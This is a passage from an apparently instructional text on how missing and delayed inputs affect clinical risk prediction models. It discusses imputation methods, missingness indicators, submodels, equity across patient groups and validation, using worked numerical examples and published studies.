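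The column on timing should give the time when a value became available to the model, which can be much later than the time recorded beside it. A nurse may take a pulse at 09:00 and enter it at 15:00 with the earlier time attached. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports that entries at the University of Michigan's hospital usually took between a day and a week to reach the research database that developers use. For a live model, the team built a faster feed with a delay of less than eight hours. That limit matched the length of a typical nursing shift, because staff can take that long to enter information that isn't urgent.

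### Four causes of a blank

A missing result may be pending, like the lactate in the earlier emergency department example, and a later score can use it. Other results, like the urine cultures in the study by Iscoe and colleagues, always come too late to be used.

Often a result is missing because no doctor ordered the test. That choice usually depends on the patient's condition. For example, doctors are less likely to order a white blood cell count for a patient who is doing well. Missing information about diagnoses can go unnoticed. Records seldom show that a doctor looked for a disease and didn't find it, so software treats the lack of a diagnosis code as the lack of the disease. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* calls this hidden missingness, and distinguishes a "strong no", which rests on good information, from a "weak no", which may only mean that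 nobody looked.

Some sites don't collect an input at all, or stop collecting it. *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models* tests several models that predict death after hip fracture surgery, using data from an American surgical registry. The registry no longer recorded one input, recent weight loss, in 2021 and 2022, so the researchers had to drop those years. Sites can also record the same input differently. The nine emergency departments in Iscoe and colleagues' study reported urinalysis results on several scales, which the researchers had to convert to one. Without such a conversion, software could treat a valid result as missing.

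Recording habits also differ between countries. *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* found that 68% of patients in an Australian dataset and 55% in a Canadian one had no body mass index recorded in the previous year. A model that uses body mass index would lack this input for most patients in either dataset.

When a data feed breaks, the model may not receive values that staff recorded. During the Michigan trial, the software failed to produce scores on 10 of 356 days, and a fault in the feed of admissions and transfers delayed some data from mid-December to February. Ötles and colleagues later recalculated every score from the research database. For 46 hospital stays, the live and recalculated scores differed by more than 50 percentage points, and 41 of those stays included many days on which the software had failed to run.

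An input can be missing because the test is pending, because it wasn't ordered, because a data feed broke, or because the site doesn't collect it. Only the first two reflect a doctor's judgement of the patient, so a hospital should count the four causes separately, even if the software treats them alike.

### Lost information at a fixed threshold

Suppose a model has a single input, a test that is positive in 20% of patients. The risk of disease is 40% after a positive result and 2.5% after a negative one, so the overall risk is

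0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 8% + 2% = 10%

The hospital flags patients at a risk of 20% or more. In the first two rows below, all 1,000 patients have the test. In the last three, a randomly chosen half don't have it, and the model gives those patients the correct average risk of 10%.

| Situation | Test result | Patients | Ill | Risk score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested | Positive | 200 | 80 | 40% | Yes |
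| Everyone tested | Negative | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | No |
| Half tested | Positive | 100 | 40 | 40% | Yes |
| Half tested | Negative | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | No |
| Half tested | Missing | 500 | 50 | 10% | No |

When every patient has the test, the hospital finds 80 of the 100 ill patients, a sensitivity of 80%. When half the patients lack it, the hospital finds 40, and sensitivity falls to 40%. The hospital flags none of the 50 ill patients in the untested half, although 40 of them would have tested positive.

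The scores are still perfectly calibrated. Of the 500 patients scored at 10%, 50 are ill. Recalibration therefore can't help, and the hospital wouldn't see the problem on a calibration plot. The average risk is the best estimate for a patient when the model has no other information, but it puts all such patients on the same side of the threshold, so in this case none of them are flagged.

False alarms also halve, from 120 to 60, and the share of flags that are correct stays at 40%. Staff who see only the flags would notice fewer of them but no change in their accuracy. At a 20% threshold, which implies a harm ratio of 1/4, net benefit falls from 0.050 to 0.025. The hospital now misses 60 ill patients instead of 20, which would be hard to infer from the fall in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.75.

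Real models have more inputs, and the loss is smaller when the remaining inputs carry much of the same information as the missing one. In *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a model that predicts kidney damage after a heart X-ray with injected dye. They used data from 2,677 patients at one hospital in south-western China and tested the model on 1,539 at another. One of its eight inputs was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, and many patients had no result for it. Versions of the model with fewer inputs did about as well at the second hospital, so a hospital that often lacked the test would lose little by leaving it out.

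In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, the best single machine learning model could score the breast cancer patients whom PREDICT v3 could not, but less accurately.

In the Michigan trial, Ötles and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model lost when it ran on live data instead of data from a research database. The model predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. It scored 26,864 stays between July 2020 and June 2021, and 188 of the patients became infected. Clinicians did not see the scores. The model's AUROC was 0.767 on the live data and 0.783 on the research database's records of the same stays. The previous year's AUROC, also from the research database, was 0.778, so the drop on live data did not come from a change in patients or care.

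Of 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live data and the database for at least one patient on one day, and 20% differed more than 1% of the time. The researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the database version. In the first half of the trial, replacing patients' medication history raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, the largest gain from any group. The researchers had expected a patient's history to be the same in both sources, but the live system had to combine two sets of tables to cover the days before older entries reached the database.

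The overall loss was small, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. But the researchers had built the live feed for this model and checked it carefully, so a hospital that connects a model to an existing feed could lose more accuracy.

### Scores distorted by an inserted value

In the worked example, the model gave untested patients the correct average risk. Many systems instead insert an average value for the missing input and run the usual formula, which gives a different answer. Coding a positive test as 1 and a negative one as 0, the logistic model that gives the two correct risks has these weights:

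- b₀ = ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66
- b₁ = ln(0.40/0.60) − b₀ = −0.41 + 3.66 = 3.26

Since 20% of tests are positive, the average value is 0.2. Inserting it gives

b₀ + 0.2 × b₁ = −3.66 + 0.65 = −3.01

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^3.01) = 4.7%

The true risk in the untested half is 10%, but the model now predicts less than 5%. It treats each untested patient as one-fifth positive, although each is either positive or negative, and the formula cannot account for this. The formula converts the sum into a probability along a curve that bends upward below a risk of 50%, so the risk at the average input is lower than the average of the patients' risks.

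Other inserted values can be worse. A "normal" value here means a negative test, which produces a score of 2.5%, a quarter of the true risk. Inserting the median has the same effect because more than half of all tests are negative. Medians are a common choice, and Zhao and colleagues used them for both numerical and yes-or-no inputs.

All these scores fall below the 20% threshold, so the untested patients are not flagged, and the hospital finds the same 40 ill patients whichever value the software inserts. But a doctor may send a patient home at a score of 2.5% and order the missing test at 10%. Inserting the average test value also makes the model predict about 74 ill patients among the 1,000, when there are 100. A hospital that saw this shortfall might recalibrate every score upwards, including the tested patients' scores, which were already right.

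An inserted value may also come from a different hospital. Zhao and colleagues calculated their medians at the first hospital and used them unchanged at the second, where kidney damage was more common (16% of patients compared with 11%). This is a fair test, because a new hospital would receive the model with its medians already set. But the medians describe a typical patient at the first hospital, and a typical patient at the second may be sicker. The model underestimated risk for lower-risk patients at the second hospital, and the medians are one of several possible explanations.

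### When the blank predicts the outcome

In the worked example, patients lacked the test at random. In practice, doctors decide whom to test, and their decisions contain information about the patient's health. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, describes a general practitioner who sees no need to measure a patient's cholesterol. Patients without a measurement probably have a better outlook than patients with one, whatever the result. He also cites research that found that, for many common laboratory tests, the time of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did.

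Statisticians call missingness informative when the absence of an input itself predicts the outcome. Developers can use this information by adding a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 when a value is absent and 0 when it is present. The model then learns a separate weight for this indicator.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, tested this on 672 inpatients at a Chinese hospital. About half had hepatitis, or liver inflammation, and the rest had cirrhosis, the scarring that can follow it. The researchers replaced each missing value with the median and trained three kinds of model with and without indicators.

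| Model | AUROC without indicators | AUROC with indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees | 0.754 | 0.841 |
| Support vector machine | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Histogram gradient boosting | 0.797 | 0.822 |

The most useful indicators included those for AFP and PIVKA-II, two blood markers of liver cancer. Cirrhosis raises the risk of liver cancer, so a doctor who already suspects cirrhosis has more reason to order these tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from doctors' suspicions, and if so, they would learn little from a flag. Yang and colleagues list clinical suspicion among the possible influences on which tests doctors order, along with cost, insurance, the admitting department and local routines. They regard the indicators as signals that depend on the hospital, and advise against reading them as signs of disease.

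The test set had only 135 patients, so each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.07 or 0.08 in either direction. The improvement appeared in all three models, but all three were tested on the same patients, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Missingness is informative in intensive care too. *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records*, a review of critical care data, cites work in which more than 40% of the inputs chosen by automatic selection methods were missingness indicators. Missingness became more informative on the second and third days of a stay, when doctors order tests more selectively.

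**The curse of knowing.** Groenwold objects that this signal depends on doctors' behaviour, which the model can change. Suppose a practice adopts a model in which a missing cholesterol result lowers the patient's score. Doctors learn that the model uses cholesterol and start measuring it in patients they would not have tested before. A missing result then no longer indicates that a doctor considered the patient healthy, but the model still lowers the score.

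Groenwold simulated the effect with 20,000 artificial patients, of whom about 34% had the outcome. One input was missing for about half of them, mostly those at low risk, and the model included a missingness indicator. He then applied the model to 20,000 new patients under four patterns of missing data.

| Pattern when the model runs | AUROC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in development | 0.699 | Almost none |
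| Nobody lacks the input | 0.663 | 10 percentage points too high |
| A random half lack it | 0.541 | 2 points too low |
| Everybody lacks it | 0.500 | 15 points too low |

When values were missing in the original pattern, the model had a higher AUROC than the 0.663 of a model that Groenwold built and tested on complete data. Knowing that a value was missing helped prediction more than the value itself would have, because the missingness also reflected a second risk factor that was not among the model's inputs.

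The model's risk scores were too high when every patient had the measurement. During development, only patients at higher risk had it, so the model learned to associate having the measurement with higher risk. Its AUROC equalled that of the model built on complete data, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed the problem.

When the gaps were random, the model overestimated risk by about 10 points in patients who had been measured and underestimated it by about 15 points in the others. These errors nearly canceled out, so the average error was only two points, but the model could hardly rank patients by risk.

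The simulation shows that the effect can occur but does not measure how often it does. Groenwold calls it an illustration and asks for research on the size of the effect in practice. He also expects the effect to depend on how the model is presented to clinicians. Doctors can see a model's inputs on a paper score chart. If the model runs inside the record software and only flags patients, they may never learn which inputs it uses and may not change what they order.

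The pattern of missing inputs can also change even if no doctor knows about the model. A laboratory may add a test to its standard panel, or a data feed may fail. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the term missingness shift for any difference in the pattern between development, validation and use. It warns that developers can cause a shift themselves if, to avoid gaps in the study data, they collect inputs that won't be available in practice.

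The paper distinguishes two probabilities a developer might estimate. One is the patient's risk given the available inputs and the fact that the others are missing. The other is the risk given the available inputs alone. The first uses more information, so it is more accurate while the pattern of missing inputs stays the same. A change in that pattern can distort the first estimate enough to cancel its advantage, but does not affect a sound estimate of the second. The developer should choose between them before designing the model.

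This advantage isn't guaranteed, even when the pattern holds. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) simulated yearly visits by older adults to predict falls, with 20% or 50% of some inputs missing. Adding indicators made almost no difference to AUROC, even when the simulated outcome depended on what was missing. The paper cites an earlier simulation in which indicators helped more as missingness became more informative, and did no harm when it was uninformative. The breast cancer study found no association between missing inputs and five-year survival.

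A hospital therefore can't assume it would see the large improvement found in the liver study. Before relying on a model with indicators, it should compare outcomes between its own patients with and without each input, and consider whether the reasons for missing inputs are likely to last.

### Validation on complete records

Many validation studies have dropped patients with missing inputs. In the worked example, a researcher who did this would analyse only the 500 tested patients, find that the model flagged 40 of the 50 who were ill, and report a sensitivity of 80%. The model's sensitivity across all the hospital's patients would be 40%. The published figure would mislead the hospital because it applies only to patients with complete data, even though the calculation is correct and the tested patients, who were selected at random, are typical of the rest.

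When inputs are missing for reasons other than chance, patients with complete data differ from the others. The hip fracture study began with 68,517 patients and excluded everyone who lacked an input, which left 47,276. The inputs most often missing were a clotting test (14% of patients) and body mass index (13%). The models' published accuracy therefore doesn't directly measure how well they work for the excluded 31%, some of whom may have lacked results because their surgery was urgent or because they seemed well.

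Excluding patients who lack a measurement can make a model's accuracy look either higher or lower than it is, so a hospital can't correct a published figure by assuming it is too high. In Groenwold's simulation, a model built and tested only on patients with the measurement had an AUROC of 0.618, compared with 0.663 when every patient had it. Most patients at low risk had no measurement, so the remaining patients were more alike and harder to rank by risk.

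Some researchers exclude patients before measuring how much data is missing. Yang and colleagues removed patients with fewer than 40 laboratory measurements, so their results describe heavily tested patients. Zhao and colleagues needed a blood test taken 48 to 72 hours after the heart X-ray to detect kidney damage, and included only patients with the necessary results. Patients who went home sooner would often not have had this test. A hospital that wants to score everyone at the time of the X-ray should therefore check how the researchers chose patients, as well as how they handled missing inputs.

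### Groups with less complete records

If records are less complete for one group, all these problems affect that group more. Young Juhn's group at the Mayo Clinic published an early study of this question, *Assessing socioeconomic bias in machine learning algorithms in health care* (2022). It examined models that predict asthma attacks in children. The researchers measured families' socioeconomic status by the size and value of their homes. The balanced error rate, which is the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, was 1.35 times as high for children in the lowest socioeconomic quarter as for the others.

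The poorer children's records were also less complete. Asthma severity was missing for 41% of them, compared with 24% of the other children, and 12% met the criteria for asthma without having a diagnosis, compared with 9.8%. Juhn's group suggested incomplete records as a possible reason for the higher error rate. The study was small, came from a single site and did not test whether more complete records would have closed the gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a later review, attributes the gap partly to missing data, which is a stronger claim than the original evidence supports.

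In *Mining for Equitable Health*, Getzen, Ungar and colleagues (2023) deliberately removed data to imitate different levels of access to care, because nobody knows exactly what is missing from real records. They removed related entries together. For example, a patient whose diabetes diagnosis is missing usually has no insulin prescription on record either. Random deletion would often leave one of the two, so a model could infer the other, and missing data would look less harmful than it is.

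In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, two of the researchers said that the missing data harmed predictions more for Black patients than for White patients. The difference was strong in models that predicted high blood pressure and diabetes. They said real records have such gaps because some people struggle to get care, others visit several clinics that don't share records, and health systems in poor areas may lack the money for electronic records. The experiment shows that realistic gaps can cause unequal accuracy, but the size of the effect depends on how well the artificial gaps match real ones.

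Later results are mixed. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* (Liu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which also involved Juhn, tested four kinds of model for predicting dementia within a year. It used two groups of Minnesota residents, of 3,041 and 19,572 people. Error rates were generally higher for people of lower socioeconomic status in both groups, but the results varied with the measure of status. The study did not test whether missing data were the cause.

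*Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* reports the reverse for models that predict childhood obesity. The models performed slightly better for African American patients and for those on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, than for patients overall.

The gaps also differ from one input to another. Pradhan and colleagues studied lactate tests in 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis. After adjustment for illness and other factors, Black patients had slightly higher odds of a test on the first day than White patients (odds ratio 1.19, 95% interval 1.06 to 1.34). Asian and Hispanic patients had about the same odds as White patients, and women had 6% fewer tests than men over their stay. In the review of critical care data, however, White patients had their blood pressure and oxygen levels checked more often than Black and Hispanic patients. A hospital can't infer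 from a general pattern of disadvantage which inputs a group will lack, so it should fill in the inventory's column on missing patients separately for each group.

Developers can limit the problem by leaving out the inputs whose completeness varies most. Iscoe and colleagues left medical history out of their urinary infection model partly for this reason, although 78% of the patients with an infection had a previous one on record, compared with 33% of the others. They judged that avoiding differences in access to care and record-keeping justified losing a strong predictor.

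Filling in missing inputs doesn't necessarily make a model more equitable. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, reports that filling gaps in problem lists, the part of the record that holds a patient's current conditions, made a triage model more accurate for both Black and White patients, but more so for White patients. For a second model, which selected patients for palliative care, no method of handling missing data removed the existing disparity. Missingness indicators produced the largest disparity and would have directed more palliative care to White patients.

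## Choosing what the model does when an input is missing

When an input is missing, the software can withhold the score, wait for the input, estimate it, or use a model that doesn't need it. The hospital or vendor has to choose in advance, because the software may have only seconds to produce a score.

The earlier example of 1,000 patients shows how much the choice can matter. Patients had a 40% risk of disease if they tested positive and a 2.5% risk if they tested negative. The hospital flagged patients with a risk of 20% or more. Half the patients had no test, and 50 of those 500 were ill.

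### Refusing to score, or waiting

The simplest rule is to return no score if any input on a mandatory list is missing. This rule needs only the list and never bases a score on a guess, but it can leave many patients without a score. According to the review *Methodological issues of the electronic health records' use*, most prediction models can't give a risk estimate when an input is missing, which delays their adoption.

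In the example, the hospital would have no score for half its patients, and staff may assume that patients without an alert are at low risk. The software should therefore show when it could not score a patient and which input was missing.

Refusing to score works best when someone can supply the missing input in time. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. The record software ran it while the patient was under anaesthetic, when the doctor could not fill in missing information, so the researchers developed a way to estimate it.

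If a result is pending, the software can wait for it before calculating the score. This requires a record of which tests doctors have ordered, a time limit, and a fallback method for when the limit passes. For the man with a fever whose lactate result arrived at 15:05, waiting would have delayed a 14:30 score by 35 minutes. Waiting is pointless if nobody ordered the test. A hospital can also calculate a provisional score immediately and replace it when the result arrives.

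### Inserting a single value

The software can insert **an average** for the missing input. Developers store the mean or median of each input, or its most common category, so the method needs one stored value per input and no other information about the patient. Developers can also store separate averages for different kinds of patient. QRISK3, a later version of the British cardiovascular model, inserts the average for people of the same age and sex (Hong, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*).

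Replacing a missing input with an average ignores everything else in the patient's record and can distort the score, as it did for the untested patients in the example, who scored 4.7% instead of 10%. The method is popular because it is easy to run. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, a protocol for a live model of blood clot risk, uses medians for missing numerical inputs and an "unknown" category for the others. The researchers explain that a more elaborate method would probably require running additional models in real time.

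Filling in the population median may be good enough if the missing input isn't very important. *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values* (Berkelmans, Read and colleagues, 2022) found that medians worked about as well as more complex methods in cardiovascular models. The methods differed only when age, the most important input, was missing.

The software can insert the patient's **last recorded value**. It also needs the time of that measurement, and the hospital should set a limit on how old the value can be. This method can't help if the patient has no earlier measurement, and it fails when the patient's condition changes quickly. For example, a pulse of 80 at 09:00 is misleading at 15:00 if the patient started bleeding at noon.

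*Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, a 2025 comparison by Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, tested this method on data from a children's intensive care unit in San Francisco. The data covered 886 children and 1,220 periods on a ventilator, divided into four-hour windows. One model predicted whether doctors would successfully take the child off the ventilator, and another predicted blood pressure. The researchers filled every gap to make a complete dataset, then deleted values in different patterns and amounts to create 300 incomplete datasets for each outcome.

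Carrying the last value forward reproduced the deleted numbers more accurately than any other method. It also generally gave the best predictions, but only by an average of 1.3% over the other methods of filling gaps. For the ventilator model, a more complex method had a slightly higher AUROC except when the amount of missing data was doubled. The amount of missing data affected performance more than the reason it was missing did.

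The design may have favoured the winning method, because the researchers had filled many of the original gaps using the values recorded just before and after them. When they checked only the values that staff had recorded, the method was still among the best. It worked best for inputs that changed slowly. The result may not hold in general practice, where months can pass between measurements.

**The software can estimate a missing input from the patient's other data.** In regression imputation, developers fit an equation for each incomplete input that predicts it from the others. The software then uses the stored equations to fill gaps in a new patient's data. Mi and colleagues recommend this method for models that must score future patients, because the equations don't use the outcome and the software needs only their coefficients.

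An imputation equation can't fill in a missing value if the inputs it relies on are missing too. *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* addresses this problem for a prediction model used in surgical patients. Its imputation models are based on information that is always available at the start of a procedure, including the patient's age and sex and whether the surgery is outpatient.

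A more flexible version stores the mean and spread of every input and the correlations between them. The software can then estimate any missing input from whichever others are present. With one known input, the formula is

estimate = mean of missing input + r × (SD of missing input / SD of known input) × (known value − its mean)

where r is the correlation between the two inputs and SD is the standard deviation. Suppose systolic blood pressure has a mean of 140 and an SD of 20, body mass index has a mean of 27 and an SD of 4, and their correlation is 0.3. For a patient with a body mass index of 35, the estimated blood pressure is

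140 + 0.3 × (20/4) × (35 − 27) = 152

This is a better guess than 140 but still rough, because the patient's true blood pressure varies around it with an SD of about 19, only slightly less than the original 20.

*Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with inserting the mean in data from two groups of cardiovascular patients.

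| Measure | Mean inserted | Patient-specific estimate | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the sum inside the risk formula | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C statistic | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1 |

Calibration-in-the-large shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average. A calibration slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The patient-specific method was better on every measure, although it improved ranking only slightly. It worked best when it also used auxiliary variables, which are facts in the record that the prediction model doesn't use.

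When the researchers used an imputation model developed in a different group of patients, calibration got worse, but the C statistic stayed about the same. They therefore recommend updating the imputation model for each new setting. A companion study, *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models* (2021), found that estimates of individual inputs were not always much better than using the mean. The method seemed most useful when several inputs were missing.

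Clinicians may distrust risk scores calculated from imputed inputs. In *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems* (2024), clinicians felt uncomfortable with such scores and considered the confidence intervals too wide for reliable decisions. They saw more use for the scores in education and research.

### Averaging over many imputed values

Even a good single estimate can put a patient on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose a quarter of the patients in the example have a symptom that isn't an input to the model. The test would be positive in 60% of patients with the symptom and in about 7% of the others, and the symptom gives no further information about risk once the result is known. An untested patient with the symptom has a risk of

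0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 2.5% = 25%

The hospital should flag this patient, but regression imputation would insert 0.6 for the test, and the model's formula would then give a score of 15%, which is below the threshold.

Multiple imputation avoids this error by drawing many possible values for the missing input. Of 100 draws for this patient, about 60 would be positive and 40 negative. The software calculates a risk for each draw and averages the risks, which gives about 25%. Averaging the sums inside the logistic formula instead would give 15% again.

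The method flags the 125 of the 500 untested patients who have the symptom. It finds about 31 of the 50 who are ill and raises 94 false alarms. The hospital's overall net benefit rises from 0.025 to 0.033, and would be 0.050 if everyone had the test. The gain depends on the symptom as well as the averaging, because without related information every untested patient's average would still be 10%, below the threshold.

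Developers usually perform multiple imputation with chained equations. The software first fills each gap with a provisional value. Then, for each input in turn, it fits an equation that predicts that input from the others and uses it to draw new values for the gaps. After several rounds, it saves a completed dataset, and it repeats the process to make several more. Developers fit the prediction model to each dataset and average the coefficients.

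Statisticians recommend including the outcome in the equations used to fill in missing values when developing a model. Suppose a blood marker is usually high in ill patients. If the equations leave out the outcome, the values they fill in will tend to be too low for ill patients and too high for healthy ones, so the marker will look less useful than it is. But nobody knows a new patient's outcome when the model runs. If the software leaves it out, it fills gaps differently from the way the developers did.

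The procedure is also hard to apply to a single new patient, because it estimates its equations from a whole dataset. Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, explain that standard software generally doesn't let developers extract the final equations. One proposed solution is to add the new patient to the development data and run the imputation again, but the hospital would then need the original patients' data and enough computing power to do this for every score. Digitale and colleagues found rerunning the imputation infeasible with a dataset the size of theirs.

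Some developers have avoided these problems by saving the imputation models. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with COVID-19, proposes using saved models for new patients and reporting the range of risks along with the average. The range would show a doctor how much the missing data could change the score.

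Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, treated the unknown outcome as another missing value. Their software imputed a temporary outcome, used it to help fill in the missing inputs, and then discarded it. Performance was about the same as when they left the outcome out. Because their inputs predicted the outcome only weakly, they warn that including it could matter more in other settings.

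In Sisk and colleagues' simulations, the best way to impute missing inputs during development depended on whether inputs would also be missing in use. If they would, predictions were much better calibrated when developers left the outcome out of the imputation, as it must be in use. If every input was always available in use, multiple imputation with the outcome included was best. Regression imputation often performed as well as multiple imputation when it left out the outcome, but performed badly when it included the outcome.

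### Letting the model use the gaps

**Missingness indicators.** Besides the indicators themselves, the software needs only a fixed value to insert in each gap.

Gao and colleagues tested missing-value indicators on 30,862 episodes in which patients at a Belgian hospital had a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. Each day, the model predicted whether the patient would have a bloodstream infection within seven days. The highest average AUROC on any day was 0.782 with indicators, 0.776 when medians or most common categories replaced missing values, and 0.768 with regression imputation. Adding a more complex imputation method to the indicators raised it only to 0.783.

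These differences are small, and the researchers developed and tested the models on patients from the same hospital and the same two years. Indicators can fail when recording habits change. One input was ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, which doctors at the hospital rarely ordered after 2017. Gao and colleagues also imagine a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check. A completed check would then no longer show that a nurse was concerned about the patient.

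Indicators can also do harm if the hospital later requires complete data. In Sisk and colleagues' simulations, this happened when missingness depended on the outcome. The model had learned different baseline risks for patients with and without the input, so it underestimated average risk once every patient had the input recorded.

**Models that handle missing inputs.** Some machine learning methods can make predictions without filling in missing values. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, repeatedly split patients by criteria such as whether lactate is above 2. At each such split, training assigns patients with no lactate result to whichever side gives better predictions. A new patient with no lactate result goes to the same side.

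In the San Francisco study, this method predicted successful removal of the ventilator almost as well as carrying the last value forward, judged by the average of sensitivity and specificity, and it required no extra computation to fill gaps. But the trees can learn from the pattern of missing inputs, as a model with indicators can, so Digitale and colleagues advise monitoring that pattern for changes.

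Hong and colleagues developed a neural network that also takes incomplete data directly. They tested it in simulations where 15 of 20 inputs could be missing, and measured the squared error between predicted and true risk over time. When the pattern of missing inputs differed between training and testing, the error rose from 0.158 to 0.163 for the new network and from 0.158 to 0.171 for a model with indicators, but hardly changed for regression imputation (0.167 to 0.166). Indicators were thus more accurate than regression imputation while the pattern held and slightly less accurate after it changed, although the latter difference was smaller than the variation between simulation runs.

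Developers can fit a separate model, or **submodel**, for each combination of available inputs. The software checks which inputs a patient has and uses the matching submodel. In the example, a submodel based on the symptom alone would give untested patients the correct risks of 25% and 5%.

Developers can fit a submodel in two ways. They can use only past patients who lacked the same inputs, so that the submodel reflects whatever was different about those patients. Or they can use all past patients and ignore the inputs that will be missing. The second method gives them more data and makes the submodel less dependent on doctors' test-ordering habits, but it may give the wrong risk for patients whom doctors chose not to test.

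The number of possible submodels doubles with each input that can be missing, so eight such inputs give 256 combinations of available and missing inputs. One of Hong and colleagues' datasets, from British general practices, had 28 laboratory measurements and therefore more than 268 million possible combinations. Its 77,175 patients had 9,505 different combinations, an average of about eight patients each, which is far too few to fit a model. A new patient may also have a combination that no earlier patient had. Submodels are therefore most practical when a few combinations cover most patients, such as when one site never measures lactate, but the software still needs another method for the remaining patients.

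### Validating the model and the method as one unit

The way the software fills in missing inputs affects the scores, so a validation study should test it along with the model. Hoogland, van Barreveld and colleagues pointed out in *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model* (2020) that the method has to work for one new patient at a time, so the standard missing-data methods used in model development can't be applied directly. They proposed validating models with methods that hospitals can also use in practice. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to external validation, similarly advises testing the method the model's developers recommend first. Most developers don't recommend one, so researchers may have to test several plausible methods.

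Tsvetanova and colleagues investigated which combinations of methods are safe. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation. The model had two inputs, one of which was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. The reasons the input was missing could differ between the two datasets.

The researchers tested combinations of five approaches to missing data: dropping incomplete patients, inserting the mean, regression imputation, multiple imputation and submodels. They ran multiple imputation with and without the outcome. For each combination, they measured how much worse the model performed in use than the true model, and how far the model's validation result differed from its performance in use.

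Their recommendations depend on whether the hospital will allow gaps:

- **Gaps allowed in use.** Developers and validators should handle missing inputs in the same way as the live software.
- **Complete inputs required in use.** If the research data have gaps, developers and validators should use multiple imputation that includes the outcome.

The second recommendation worked for most causes of missing data, but it could fail when whether a value was missing depended on the value itself, for example if patients with the worst lungs were too breathless to complete a lung test.

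The researchers also tested the methods on records of 6,600 people who had part of a lung removed in Manchester or Liverpool, 204 of whom died within 90 days. The input most often missing was a measure of how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood, which was missing for 18% of patients. When the live model was going to use regression or multiple imputation, validating it with either one gave similar results, but dropping incomplete patients, inserting means or using submodels during validation gave quite different results. The effect of handling missing inputs differently in validation and live use may be larger than this test showed, because every variable with more than 20% of its values missing had been removed before the researchers received the data.

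The error in a validation result depended mainly on how researchers filled in missing values during validation, and much less on how the developers had done so. A hospital testing an existing model should therefore use the method it plans to use in practice, even if the developers used another. QRISK's developers, for example, used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the live calculator inserts averages. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that a model with this mismatch should ideally have separate versions for patients with complete and incomplete data.

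Part of the evidence for matching follows from how the researchers defined performance in use. They never ran a live model, and instead used performance on the validation data under the planned method, so matching automatically produced zero validation error. But they did find that few of the alternatives were reliable substitutes, and that using a different method in development usually made the model's calibration worse.

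Matching the test to actual use also means reusing the same stored values and equations to fill in missing inputs. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, warn that fitting new imputation equations to the test data gives a biased estimate of performance when the model will be used with missing inputs. A hospital that updates the equations for its own patients, as Nijman and colleagues recommend, should use earlier data for the update and then test the result on new patients.

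Developers may also need more data than standard calculations suggest. In Martin and colleagues' simulations, models built on incomplete datasets of the usual minimum size often made predictions that were too extreme. In some scenarios, developers needed up to twice as many patients to match a model built on complete data.

### Deciding whether a missing input could change the decision

A hospital can save time by waiting only for results that might move a patient across the threshold. Jin, Mazhude and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data*, describe a method for this called Feature Sufficiency Analysis. It works in three steps:

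1. The software draws 100 sets of values for the missing inputs, based on the patient's available data and on past patients.
2. It runs the full model on each set, which gives 100 risk scores.
3. If all 100 scores fall on the same side of the threshold, it accepts the decision. Otherwise, it asks for more data.

For the untested patient with the symptom, about 60 of the 100 scores would be 40% and the rest would be 2.5%, so the software would request the test. It would almost always request the test for a patient without the symptom too, because about seven of that patient's 100 scores would be above the threshold.

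The rule is strict, but the missing inputs could still change the decision even when all 100 draws agree. If the chance of a change is 1%, all 100 draws will agree 37% of the time. If it is 5%, they will agree less than 1% of the time.

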